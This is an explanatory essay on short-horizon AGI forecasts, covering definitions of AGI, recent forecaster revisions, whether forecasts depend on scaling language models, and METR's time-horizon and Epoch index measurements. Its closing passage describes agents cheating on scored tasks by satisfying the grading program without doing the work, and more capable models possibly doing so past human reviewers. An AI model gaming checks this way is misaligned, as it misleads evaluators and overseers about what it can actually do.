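# The evidence for AGI within a few years, and whether it depends on scaling language models

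## What short-horizon AGI forecasts predict

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people do. Five years ago most forecasts put its arrival around the middle of the century, but they have since become much earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND, reports that the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions from the public, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Some forecasters give AGI a substantial probability of arriving within about two to seven years. These short-horizon forecasts raise two questions that people often treat as one: whether the evidence supports the dates, and whether the dates depend on large language models, the dominant kind of AI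 system today.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers train it in stages. First, they have the network predict each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, and after each prediction they adjust the values to make the right continuation more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant, so developers collect people's judgements of which of two answers is better and train the model to produce the preferred kind. They then use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that must pass its tests or answering a mathematics question with a known answer. This training strengthens whatever led to success. A finished model that can run code, read the results and try again is an agent. Most of the evidence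 behind short-horizon forecasts comes from models and agents built this way.

### What counts as arrival

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues use nearly the same wording, and point out that it leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make up "most". It also leaves open whether physical work counts. A system that could do every office job but couldn't do construction work would be AGI if only cognitive work counts, but perhaps not if physical work counts too.

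Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rather than AGI, and HLMI has two definitions. One requires machines to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The other, which the research group AI Impacts uses in its surveys, requires them to outperform people at every task. Machines might meet the first standard years before the second, yet Sarma and colleagues use one in their summary and the other in their chapter on definitions. Small changes in wording can also change the answers a lot. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for "full automation of labor". Because occupations consist of tasks, this 69-year gap is hard to explain, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either date.

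The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, mostly avoids such wording by forecasting narrower milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human engineers than AI's help with coding. Because the definition depends on what a company would choose, no benchmark score can establish that it has been met. It also covers only programming, so an automated coder might be useless for other work, such as a solicitor's. The group cares about this milestone because AI that writes code and does research could speed up the development of later AI.

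Two further milestones come after the coder. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. The group labels this last milestone "AGI" in its charts, but it is much stricter than the definition at the start of this section, since most work does not require a top expert.

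Metaculus ties its questions to specific tests so that it can settle them. It defines "weakly general AI" as a single system that can pass a text-based Turing test (in which judges try to tell it from a person), solve a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to, do well on the math section of the American SAT, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The "first general AI system" must pass harder tests: a long adversarial Turing test, broad exam questions, programming problems, and the assembly of a complicated model car by a robot. The robot task makes this second question more demanding than most definitions of AGI, but it is easier in other respects because a system could pass every test and still be unable to hold a job.

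### Capability, deployment and economic effect

Even forecasters who agree on a definition of AGI may be predicting the dates of different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, employment or security. AI researchers tend to forecast the first and economists the third.

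Two people can expect the same events and still give different dates for AGI, because they define it differently. Suppose an engineer and an economist agree that in 2030 some laboratory will have a system that does an accountant's job as well as an accountant, and that firms will need another fifteen years to reorganize their records, liability and staff around it. If asked when AGI will arrive, the engineer will say 2030, while the economist, who takes the question to be about the labour market, will say 2045.

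The length of the gap is uncertain. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that productivity gains across American manufacturing trailed factories' adoption of electricity by two to four decades. Software spreads faster, and they note that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A very capable system might also help deploy itself. But a company could keep such a system in-house for legal or strategic reasons, and outsiders would then learn of the capability late.

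Critics of short-horizon forecasts sometimes confuse the arrival of AGI with the social change that would follow it. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which follows a report in The Guardian, quotes Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report. He says that many people have lengthened their forecasts because AI performance is so uneven, and that the "enormous inertia" of the real world will delay complete social change. Uneven performance is a reason to expect AGI later, but inertia mostly isn't, because a laboratory can have AGI while the rest of the economy carries on as before.

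### Median, most likely year and condition

A careful forecaster assigns a probability to every possible arrival date. For example, she might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the remaining 47% spread over later decades and the possibility that it never arrives. Her most likely single year, the mode, is 2027. Her median is 2030, when the running total first passes 50% (20 + 15 + 10 + 8 = 53). She can therefore call 2027 the most likely year and still think AGI probably won't arrive by the end of it.

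Forecasts of AGI usually have this lopsided shape because AGI cannot arrive earlier than now but could arrive very late. A more specific reason is that the AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power and the research workforce to slow over time, so if AGI does not arrive soon, the remaining probability is spread thinly over many years.

This confusion affected *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known short-horizon document, which tells a detailed story in which AI automates AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder, a milestone slightly stronger than the automated coder.

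Many forecasts are also conditional. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of forecasting the chance of a stock market crash if a party wins an election, rather than the chance that the party wins. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. Before then, its forecasters had not been clear about this condition, and some had assumed the opposite of what their supplementary materials implied, so their earlier and later dates are not strictly comparable. The condition can make a large difference. For example, someone who gives a milestone a 60% chance in 2027 if nobody slows down, and sees a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it into 2028, should give it a 45% chance overall.

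The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of experts, used a different sort of condition. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) it reported a median year of 2050, on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median probability for that assumption was about 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's figures imply something like a 40% chance by 2050, and an unconditional median some way after it. (The sum is rough, because it combines medians taken across different people.)

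### Where the forecasts stand

The newest short-horizon forecasts are responses to one report. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, sent four researchers to the AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks and published their findings on 5 November 2026. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the researchers concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary.

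Five days later Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, announced that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In August Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. His model had also given a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by November as much as METR's figures suggest. METR estimates the overall speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times. The group says that other evidence also changed their minds, and that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors. Outsiders cannot inspect the data that contributed most to the revision, so a change this large deserves some caution.

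Kokotajlo brought his forecast forward during 2026. His median for the automated coder was late 2029 in January, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) records that by April he had moved it to mid-2028. The August update shortened the group's forecasts slightly again. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), a news item from October, covers a revision made about nine months earlier, reporting that in January he moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. But 2027 was the most likely year in the April 2025 scenario, whose authors already had somewhat later medians when they published it. According to HotNews.ro, 2034 was the new date for superintelligence, with autonomous coding in the early 2030s.

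Laboratory leaders have given less precise forecasts. By April 2025, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Anthropic has been more specific, but about "powerful AI", a term from an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for systems more capable than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, says a more precise one would have been better, and argues that it will probably fail. Sam Altman of OpenAI has named March 2028 as an internal goal for an automated AI researcher, but he said the company might miss it completely, so it is not a forecast like the others.

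AI Impacts published the newest survey of AI researchers at large in September 2026, with a median forecast of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). But the respondents, more than 1,000 researchers with papers at leading conferences, gave their answers in December 2024, 21 months before publication (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

| Forecaster | Target | Date of forecast | Forecast | Conditions |
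|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 10 November 2026 | Likely during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo | TED-AI | 10 November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the author | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | Automated coder | 16 August 2026 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Development as fast as technically feasible |
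| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Automated coder | 2 April 2026 | Median mid-2028 | Unclear at the time |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | 26 July 2026 | October 2032 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | Median 2050 | Arrival before 2100 |
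| AI Impacts, survey of researchers | HLMI (every task) | December 2024 | Median 2042 | No major disruption of scientific work |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | AGI, each in his own sense | By April 2025 | Within five years | None stated |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | 2025 | By early 2027 | None stated |
| Altman, OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | A goal, not a forecast |

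Only some of these rows give much information about AGI itself. TED-AI, the institute's target and AI Impacts' version of HLMI all demand more than AGI does, so each of those dates is a latest date for AGI. For example, anyone who gives TED-AI a 50% chance before 2028 must give AGI at least that. The dates for an automated coder or a superhuman AI researcher set no such limit, because either could arrive well before AI can do everyone else's work. Forecasters who expect that to follow within months are relying on a further argument that AI will speed up AI research.

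Different definitions explain part of the spread, but the widest gap reflects disagreement about what will happen. TED-AI and the institute's target are similar: both concern white-collar work, and TED-AI is if anything harder. Yet the AI Futures forecasters give TED-AI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, while the institute's median expert expects its target in 2050. The panel answered half a year before METR's report, which accounts for some of the gap but is unlikely to explain two decades.

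People who take short horizons seriously disagree about the November revisions. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the change is in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows down. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects the forecasts more thoroughly. He argues that, in data from inside OpenAI and Google, AI completes far shorter pieces of real work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap has been widening.

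## What it means for a forecast to depend on a technical approach

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that how far off AGI is depends on how new an approach it needs. Developers might change one stage of a language model's training within months, whereas replacing neural networks altogether could take decades. The post is disputing the last step of a common objection to short-horizon forecasts: language models can never become AGI, so AGI needs a new approach and must be far off. This objection has no definite meaning unless its proponents specify which of today's methods AGI would keep.

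### Levels of technical approach

The post compares AI methods to an evolutionary tree. Today's chatbots all share a recent common ancestor, and they share a much older one with everything else that descends from early neural networks. In these terms, the newer the approach AGI requires, the further back its common ancestor with language models lies. The dates below come from the post and are rough.

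| Level | Date | What systems at this level share | What would count as a new approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1950s | Simple connected units whose connection strengths change with training | Rules that people write by hand |
| Deep learning | 2010 | Many layers of these units | A network that learns in a very different way, as the brain may |
| Transformers | 2017 | Self-attention, which lets each part of the input draw directly on the other parts | Networks that read their input in order and carry forward a running summary |
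| Chat models | 2022 | Text prediction, then refinement using people's judgements | A system that learns only by trial and error |
| Reasoning models | 2024 | Further reinforcement learning, and working through a problem step by step before answering | Almost any change to the training |

The further down the table a method is, the less confident we should be that AGI will use it. The post argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one and is generally intelligent. It expresses less confidence about deep learning, which it calls a reasonable way to imitate the brain's learning on a computer. Byrnes, in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), accepts the first point but thinks the most likely route to powerful AI is a network that isn't "deep" in today's sense, since the brain's networks aren't either. He adds that experts disagree about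 whether such differences matter. The brain shows that a neural network can be generally intelligent, but it is much weaker evidence for any particular training method.

Forecasting sites show the same pattern. On Metaculus, 267 people answered Barnett's *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, and around October 2024 their median was 95%. Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?*, on which people bet play money, is a narrower question with four possible answers. In May 2026 traders gave 7% to transformers being enough, 50% to breakthroughs that build on transformers, 5% to some other large general-purpose network, and 38% to a complete change of paradigm. Hardly anyone had traded, so the numbers are poor evidence about AGI, but they show how much the probability that AGI needs "a new approach" depends on what the phrase means. It is 93% if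 any breakthrough counts, 43% if only approaches without transformers count, and 38% if only a paradigm shift counts.

Experts' disagreements are easy to misread for the same reason. Sarma and colleagues describe the main dispute as whether scaling "existing deep learning architectures" will be enough. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says language models can't reach human-level intelligence, but his proposed replacement is also a form of deep learning. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else. Both reject language models as the route to AGI, but LeCun would keep considerably more of today's technology.

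The terms "language model" and "transformer" also differ, since the first refers to how developers train a network and the second to its internal structure. Someone might therefore think that AGI will be a transformer with a different training goal, or a language model with a different structure. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that these positions have different implications, and that talk of "LLMs vs not LLMs" hides the difference.

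The most useful claim to examine for short-horizon forecasts is LLM sufficiency, the idea that scaling language models, with only incremental changes of method, is enough to reach AGI. Scaling means increasing computing power, data and model size. The transformer is a convenient benchmark for what counts as incremental. A method that differs from today's language models at least as much as the transformer differed from what came before it is a successor approach. Human feedback and reasoning training are both incremental by this standard, because developers kept the network and the text prediction and added further training stages. A stricter standard would count both as new approaches, so developers would already have changed approach twice since 2021.

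The claim that LLMs are sufficient for AGI also needs some limit on computing power, because without one it is almost trivially true and has no bearing on when AGI will arrive. In the comments on Manifold's *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?*, which stood at 60% in February 2025, one trader proposed setting a transformer's internal values so that, when run in a loop, it works through every possible computer program a little at a time. Some of those programs would be AGIs, so a language model would technically have reached AGI, though not in any useful amount of time. The question's author ruled this out by requiring useful speed and no more computing power than the whole world had when the question opened.

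### Hard cases

A language model with a lasting memory is usually still a language model. The simplest memory is a store of notes that the model can write to, search and read back as part of its input, and adding one doesn't change the network. Under a sensible rule in Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* (44% in February 2026), a system that looks things up is classified by its core model, and a system of several models by whichever does most of the reasoning and planning. By that rule, AutoGPT, an early agent program that a trader on Manifold asked about, would count as a language model, because ordinary code handled its memory while a language model planned and decided what to do next. If a system like that became AGI because its language model had improved, LLM sufficiency would be true.

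Continual learning, or learning from use, is harder to classify because the term names an ability, and we can't classify it without knowing the method behind it. A model's weights (its adjustable values) stay fixed after training, so an assistant that has spent a year at a firm has the same weights as on its first day. Developers might solve this by retraining the model each night on the day's work using existing methods, which would be incremental. But they might instead need a new method that lets the model learn from a single experience without damaging older knowledge, and that could be as big a change as the transformer.

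This affects how to interpret the views of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an article in the publication Transformer, reports that he sees a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing. Examples on Manifold's page include continual learning and better memory. Hassabis denies that language models are a dead end. The missing ideas could turn out to be incremental, so his 50% isn't the probability that LLM sufficiency is false.

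The third hard case is a model whose training consists mostly of reinforcement learning. Whether it counts as a language model depends on where its knowledge comes from. Transformer reports that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks accounts for much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding, but that most of what models know still comes from human text. A developer could use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for text prediction and still have a language model. Ineffable Intelligence, a company that the former DeepMind researcher David Silver founded, is trying to build a system that learns from its own experience without imitating human data. That would be a successor approach, even if the network inside it were a transformer. The definition doesn't settle how to classify a model that began with a little text and then learned almost everything by trial and error.

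In 2023 Byrnes argued that powerful AI would need reinforcement learning in a much more central role, and said that language models had largely succeeded by giving up on it. Developers have since used reinforcement learning heavily. This partly supports his view, because the method he emphasized turned out to be important, and partly counts against it, because developers added it to language models without replacing them.

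A world model predicts how a situation will change, often in response to an action. LeCun's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts a compressed description of what comes next rather than the exact words or pixels. Suppose the first AGI were a system of this kind that used a transformer to make its predictions. It would count as a transformer by Manifold's definition, since it would combine information across the input mainly through attention. It wouldn't be a language model, because its developers hadn't trained it to predict text. LeCun would then have been right about language models, and anyone who had bet that the first AGI would be a transformer would have won.

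In the reverse case, a language model might replace attention with some other mechanism and differ from today's models as much as the transformer differed from its predecessors. It would then be a successor approach. But if it learned from the same text and improved with scale in the same way, existing trends would probably still describe it quite well. The line between current and successor approaches is somewhat arbitrary here, so a forecaster shouldn't rely on it much.

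### Logical, evidential and causal dependence

A forecast depends logically on LLM sufficiency if denying LLM sufficiency contradicts it. "A scaled-up language model will be AGI by 2032" depends on it in this way, but "AGI will arrive by 2032" doesn't, because language models could stall in 2028 and a laboratory could still reach AGI in 2031 with something else. The usual milestones aren't defined by method either, so a system can count as an automated coder however its developers built it. Almost any published date is therefore logically independent of LLM sufficiency.

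Byrnes thinks that language models will never become "transformative AI", his term for AI that would radically change the world. But in 2023 he would rule out its arrival only for that year and, less confidently, the next. He thought 10 or 20 years was more than enough time for researchers to invent and scale up techniques that didn't yet exist, and in June 2026 he added that he basically stood by the post. He complains that critics of language models often overlook the possibility that transformative AI will come from other techniques. For instance, the writer Venkatesh Rao argued that a model trained on internet text won't be a powerful agent, though an AI with a robot body could be, and treated this as more or less settling the question. Byrnes replies that if powerful agents need robot bodies, people will build them sooner or later.

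But consistency is a very weak test, since even expecting AGI within a week is consistent with denying LLM sufficiency. People usually want to know whether a forecast depends evidentially on LLM sufficiency, meaning that its probability would fall substantially if LLM sufficiency were refuted.

How much a forecast of AGI relies on one technical approach depends on the reasons behind it. A forecast that extends a trend in language models' abilities until it reaches AGI loses much of its support if language models can't get there. A forecast based on the growing number of AI researchers and the growing supply of computing power may lose less, because other methods can use both. Sarma and colleagues group experts in a way that can obscure this difference. Their "scaling maximalists" expect AGI as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s, while their "paradigm shift advocates" mostly expect it in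 the 2030s, the 2040s or later. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that individuals may hold hybrid views, but their grouping still makes it natural to infer a date from an opinion about method.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that a forecast based on language-model trends might hold even if scaling stopped working, because laboratories would try the alternatives already available and progress would resume from where language models had left off. If so, showing that language models are not enough to reach AGI would lower the forecast only slightly. But this depends on how quickly researchers can find and scale a replacement, which needs its own evidence. How language models fail would also matter. They might lack one component that researchers could add within a year, or have a flaw that forces researchers to start again from a much earlier point.

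A forecast depends causally on language models if it requires them to help bring about AGI, even though the AGI itself isn't a language model. They might do some of the research that leads to a successor, or earn the money that pays for it. One commenter on Byrnes's post expected language models to reach a limit, but only after helping people build something better, which would then help them build something better still. The commenter thought that an automated process trying millions of ideas would find the missing algorithms. Byrnes was doubtful, and put AI coding assistants in the same category as software libraries and programmers' question-and-answer sites. He wrote that in 2023, and the assistants have become much better at coding since. However, AI that is good at improving a known method may be much less help in finding an unknown one. Sarma and colleagues describe a view that current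 systems can't reliably make the conceptual leaps a new architecture requires, so humans would have to make them first.

A forecast can depend causally on language models without depending evidentially on the claim that they will become AGI. For example, a forecaster might be sure that language models will never be AGI but expect them to discover, by 2030, a different approach that leads to it. Proof that language models are bad at original research would change her forecast, but proof that they can't become AGI wouldn't, because she already believes that.

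### Dividing up the probability

Evidential dependence can be expressed in numbers. Let S be LLM sufficiency and T the date in question. Then:

P(AGI by T) = P(S) × P(AGI by T given S) + P(not S) × P(AGI by T given not S)

The first product is the probability that S is true and AGI arrives by T. The second is the probability that S is false and AGI arrives by T anyway. Since S must be either true or false, the two add up to the whole forecast. (The first product includes cases in which language models would have been enough but some other method got there first.)

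Two invented forecasters, Ruth and Carl, both say there is a 37.5% chance of AGI by 2032.

| | Ruth | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| P(S) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| P(AGI by 2032 given S) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| P(AGI by 2032 given not S) | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| S true and AGI by 2032 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 |
| S false and AGI by 2032 | 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 | 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315 |
| Total | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Share of the total that runs through S | 80% | 16% |

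If Ruth and Carl learned today that S was false, Ruth's forecast would drop from 37.5% to 15%, and Carl's from 37.5% to 35%. Nobody could predict this difference from their original forecasts, because a date and a probability fix only the left-hand side of the equation, and many combinations of the three numbers on the right produce the same total.

The gap between a forecast as it stands and the same forecast given not S measures its evidential dependence on S. The share that runs through S is a less reliable measure, although the two go together for Ruth and Carl. Suppose a third forecaster, Mei, gives S a probability of 0.9 and thinks AGI has a 37.5% chance of arriving by 2032 whether or not S is true. Then 90% of her probability of AGI by 2032 runs through S, but refuting S wouldn't change her forecast.

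Carl's 35% assumes he learns now that S is false. If he learned it in 2029 and AGI still hadn't arrived, he should probably give a lower number, because a successor approach would have only a few years left. But by then he might also have seen another method making rapid progress.

The formula can also be used to check whether someone's stated beliefs are consistent. In 2023 Byrnes had the impression that many people who work on AI risk, when asked, put 50% or more of their probability on AI quite unlike language models, but talked and acted as if nearly all of it were on language models. Charitably, he allowed that this could be because the language-model scenario is more urgent and easier to work on. But he also thought that many people who wouldn't say "scale is all you need" effectively assumed it when guessing when powerful AI would arrive. Someone might give AGI a 50% chance by 2032,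 give S only 30%, and think AGI would be 70% likely by then if S were true. The case where S is true contributes 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the remaining 0.29 has to come from the 70% chance that S is false. That implies a chance of about 41% that some other approach reaches AGI by 2032 if language models can't, and the forecaster needs an argument for that figure.

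## The argument from capability trends

The simplest argument for AGI within a few years is an extrapolation from recent progress in AI. It has three premises: some measured ability has grown at a steady rate, the growth will continue, and the level it reaches in a few years will either amount to AGI or lead to it. Forecasters who make this argument mostly use METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both are good evidence that AI is quickly getting better at work that a computer can check, but neither does much to support the third premise.

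### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. It reflects the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The version it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can score the result. METR pays professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. (One very slow attempt distorts the geometric mean less than it would an ordinary average.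 For times of 2 hours and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 4 hours and the ordinary average is 5.) If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take.

Each model then attempts every task about six to eight times. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the decline. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which in a slightly rearranged form is:

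P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as t increases. When t equals h, the success probability is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6.

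### The series and its doubling times

The values below for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which it published in January.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
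| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The original paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January version gives the same figure for the whole period, but finds a doubling time of 131 days (a little over four months) since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of this acceleration comes from a change of tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks made the recent trend steeper by lowering the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but the exact pace depends on which tasks it includes.

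In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalized steep curves and so made every model's success rate appear to decline more gradually with task length than it did. This exaggerated the 50% horizon for the strongest models, and removing the penalty lowered recent values by up to 20%. Even a 20% cut is only a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress at the four-month doubling rate.

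A subtler problem is that multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models' horizons passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration, but not all of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past 30 minutes, and in the year between its release and that of Opus 4.6, the best horizon rose from 1 hour to 12, doubling every three months or a little more.

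### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organization Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark is poorly suited to tracking a long trend, because early models score near zero and later ones score near the maximum. Epoch assumes that each model has an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and that a model's score depends on the gap between them. It then finds the abilities and difficulties that together best fit all the known scores. This allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks.

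Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. Epoch's later estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These two figures come from different versions of the index, so the small difference between them is weak evidence of further acceleration.

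The evidence from Anthropic is stronger but harder to check. METR's November report found that the company's models, including unreleased ones, had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 on Anthropic's own index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the results for public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

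ECI and the time horizon give similar results. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 to 16 points a year, that is roughly three doublings a year, or one every four months. Both measures rely heavily on tests that a computer can score, which makes their agreement less impressive. If progress on such tests is a poor guide to other work, both will mislead in the same direction.

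### Extending the trend to a working year

A person works about 2,000 hours in a year. The horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, so it has to grow by a factor of 125 to reach a year of work, which is just under seven doublings (2^7 = 128). The date depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Time per doubling | Period with roughly that rate | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | Late 2027 |
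| 4 months | Since 2023 | Mid-2028 |
| 7 months | Since 2019 | Spring 2030 |

The starting point matters less. If the true horizon in March was only 8 hours, the trend needs one more doubling, which adds four months at the middle rate or seven at the slow one. Requiring higher reliability adds more time. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours, which is nine doublings short of a working year. Those doublings would take until spring 2029 at four months each, or mid-2031 at seven.

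The calculation starts where METR's measurements become unreliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results, warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the 228-task suite. No task in that suite takes a person more than 30 hours, so a 2,000-hour horizon is far longer than anything METR has tested.

METR has since added harder tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results on 20 November. The new tasks include ones that would take people far longer, and some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. This makes it less likely that the trend was about to break just beyond the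 old suite's limit, but most of the range up to tasks that take a person a working year is still untested.

### Whether the measurements are sound

The shortage of long tasks makes recent horizons very uncertain. Only 31 tasks in the January suite take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. The other lengths are estimates, and METR's analysis suggests that one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. The longest estimates are especially likely to be too high, which exaggerates the horizons of the best models. A rough correction for this would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%.

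Small choices in the analysis also change the estimated horizon. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because the model did very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. In another test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved its record but lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the best-fitting curve was steeper without those odd failures.

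These problems affect the level of the horizon much more than its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about 1.2 doublings, or five months at the four-month rate. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and real growth would have been faster than the chart shows.

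An agent sometimes cheats by satisfying the program that scores a task without doing the task. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a 12-hour task, of which 45 succeed honestly, 15 succeed by cheating and 40 fail. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 45% if it counts as failure, and 53% if METR discards those 15 attempts. The scoring rule therefore affects whether the model's success rate is above 50%, and so whether its horizon comes out above or below 12 hours.

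METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag possible cheating, and human reviewers then check the flagged attempts and decide whether to rescore them. For the January version, it also repaired or removed tasks that were easy to cheat on. If models cheated undetected at a constant rate, the trend would hardly change. But more capable models may be better at finding flaws in a scoring program and exploiting them without reviewers noticing, which would make growth look faster than it is.

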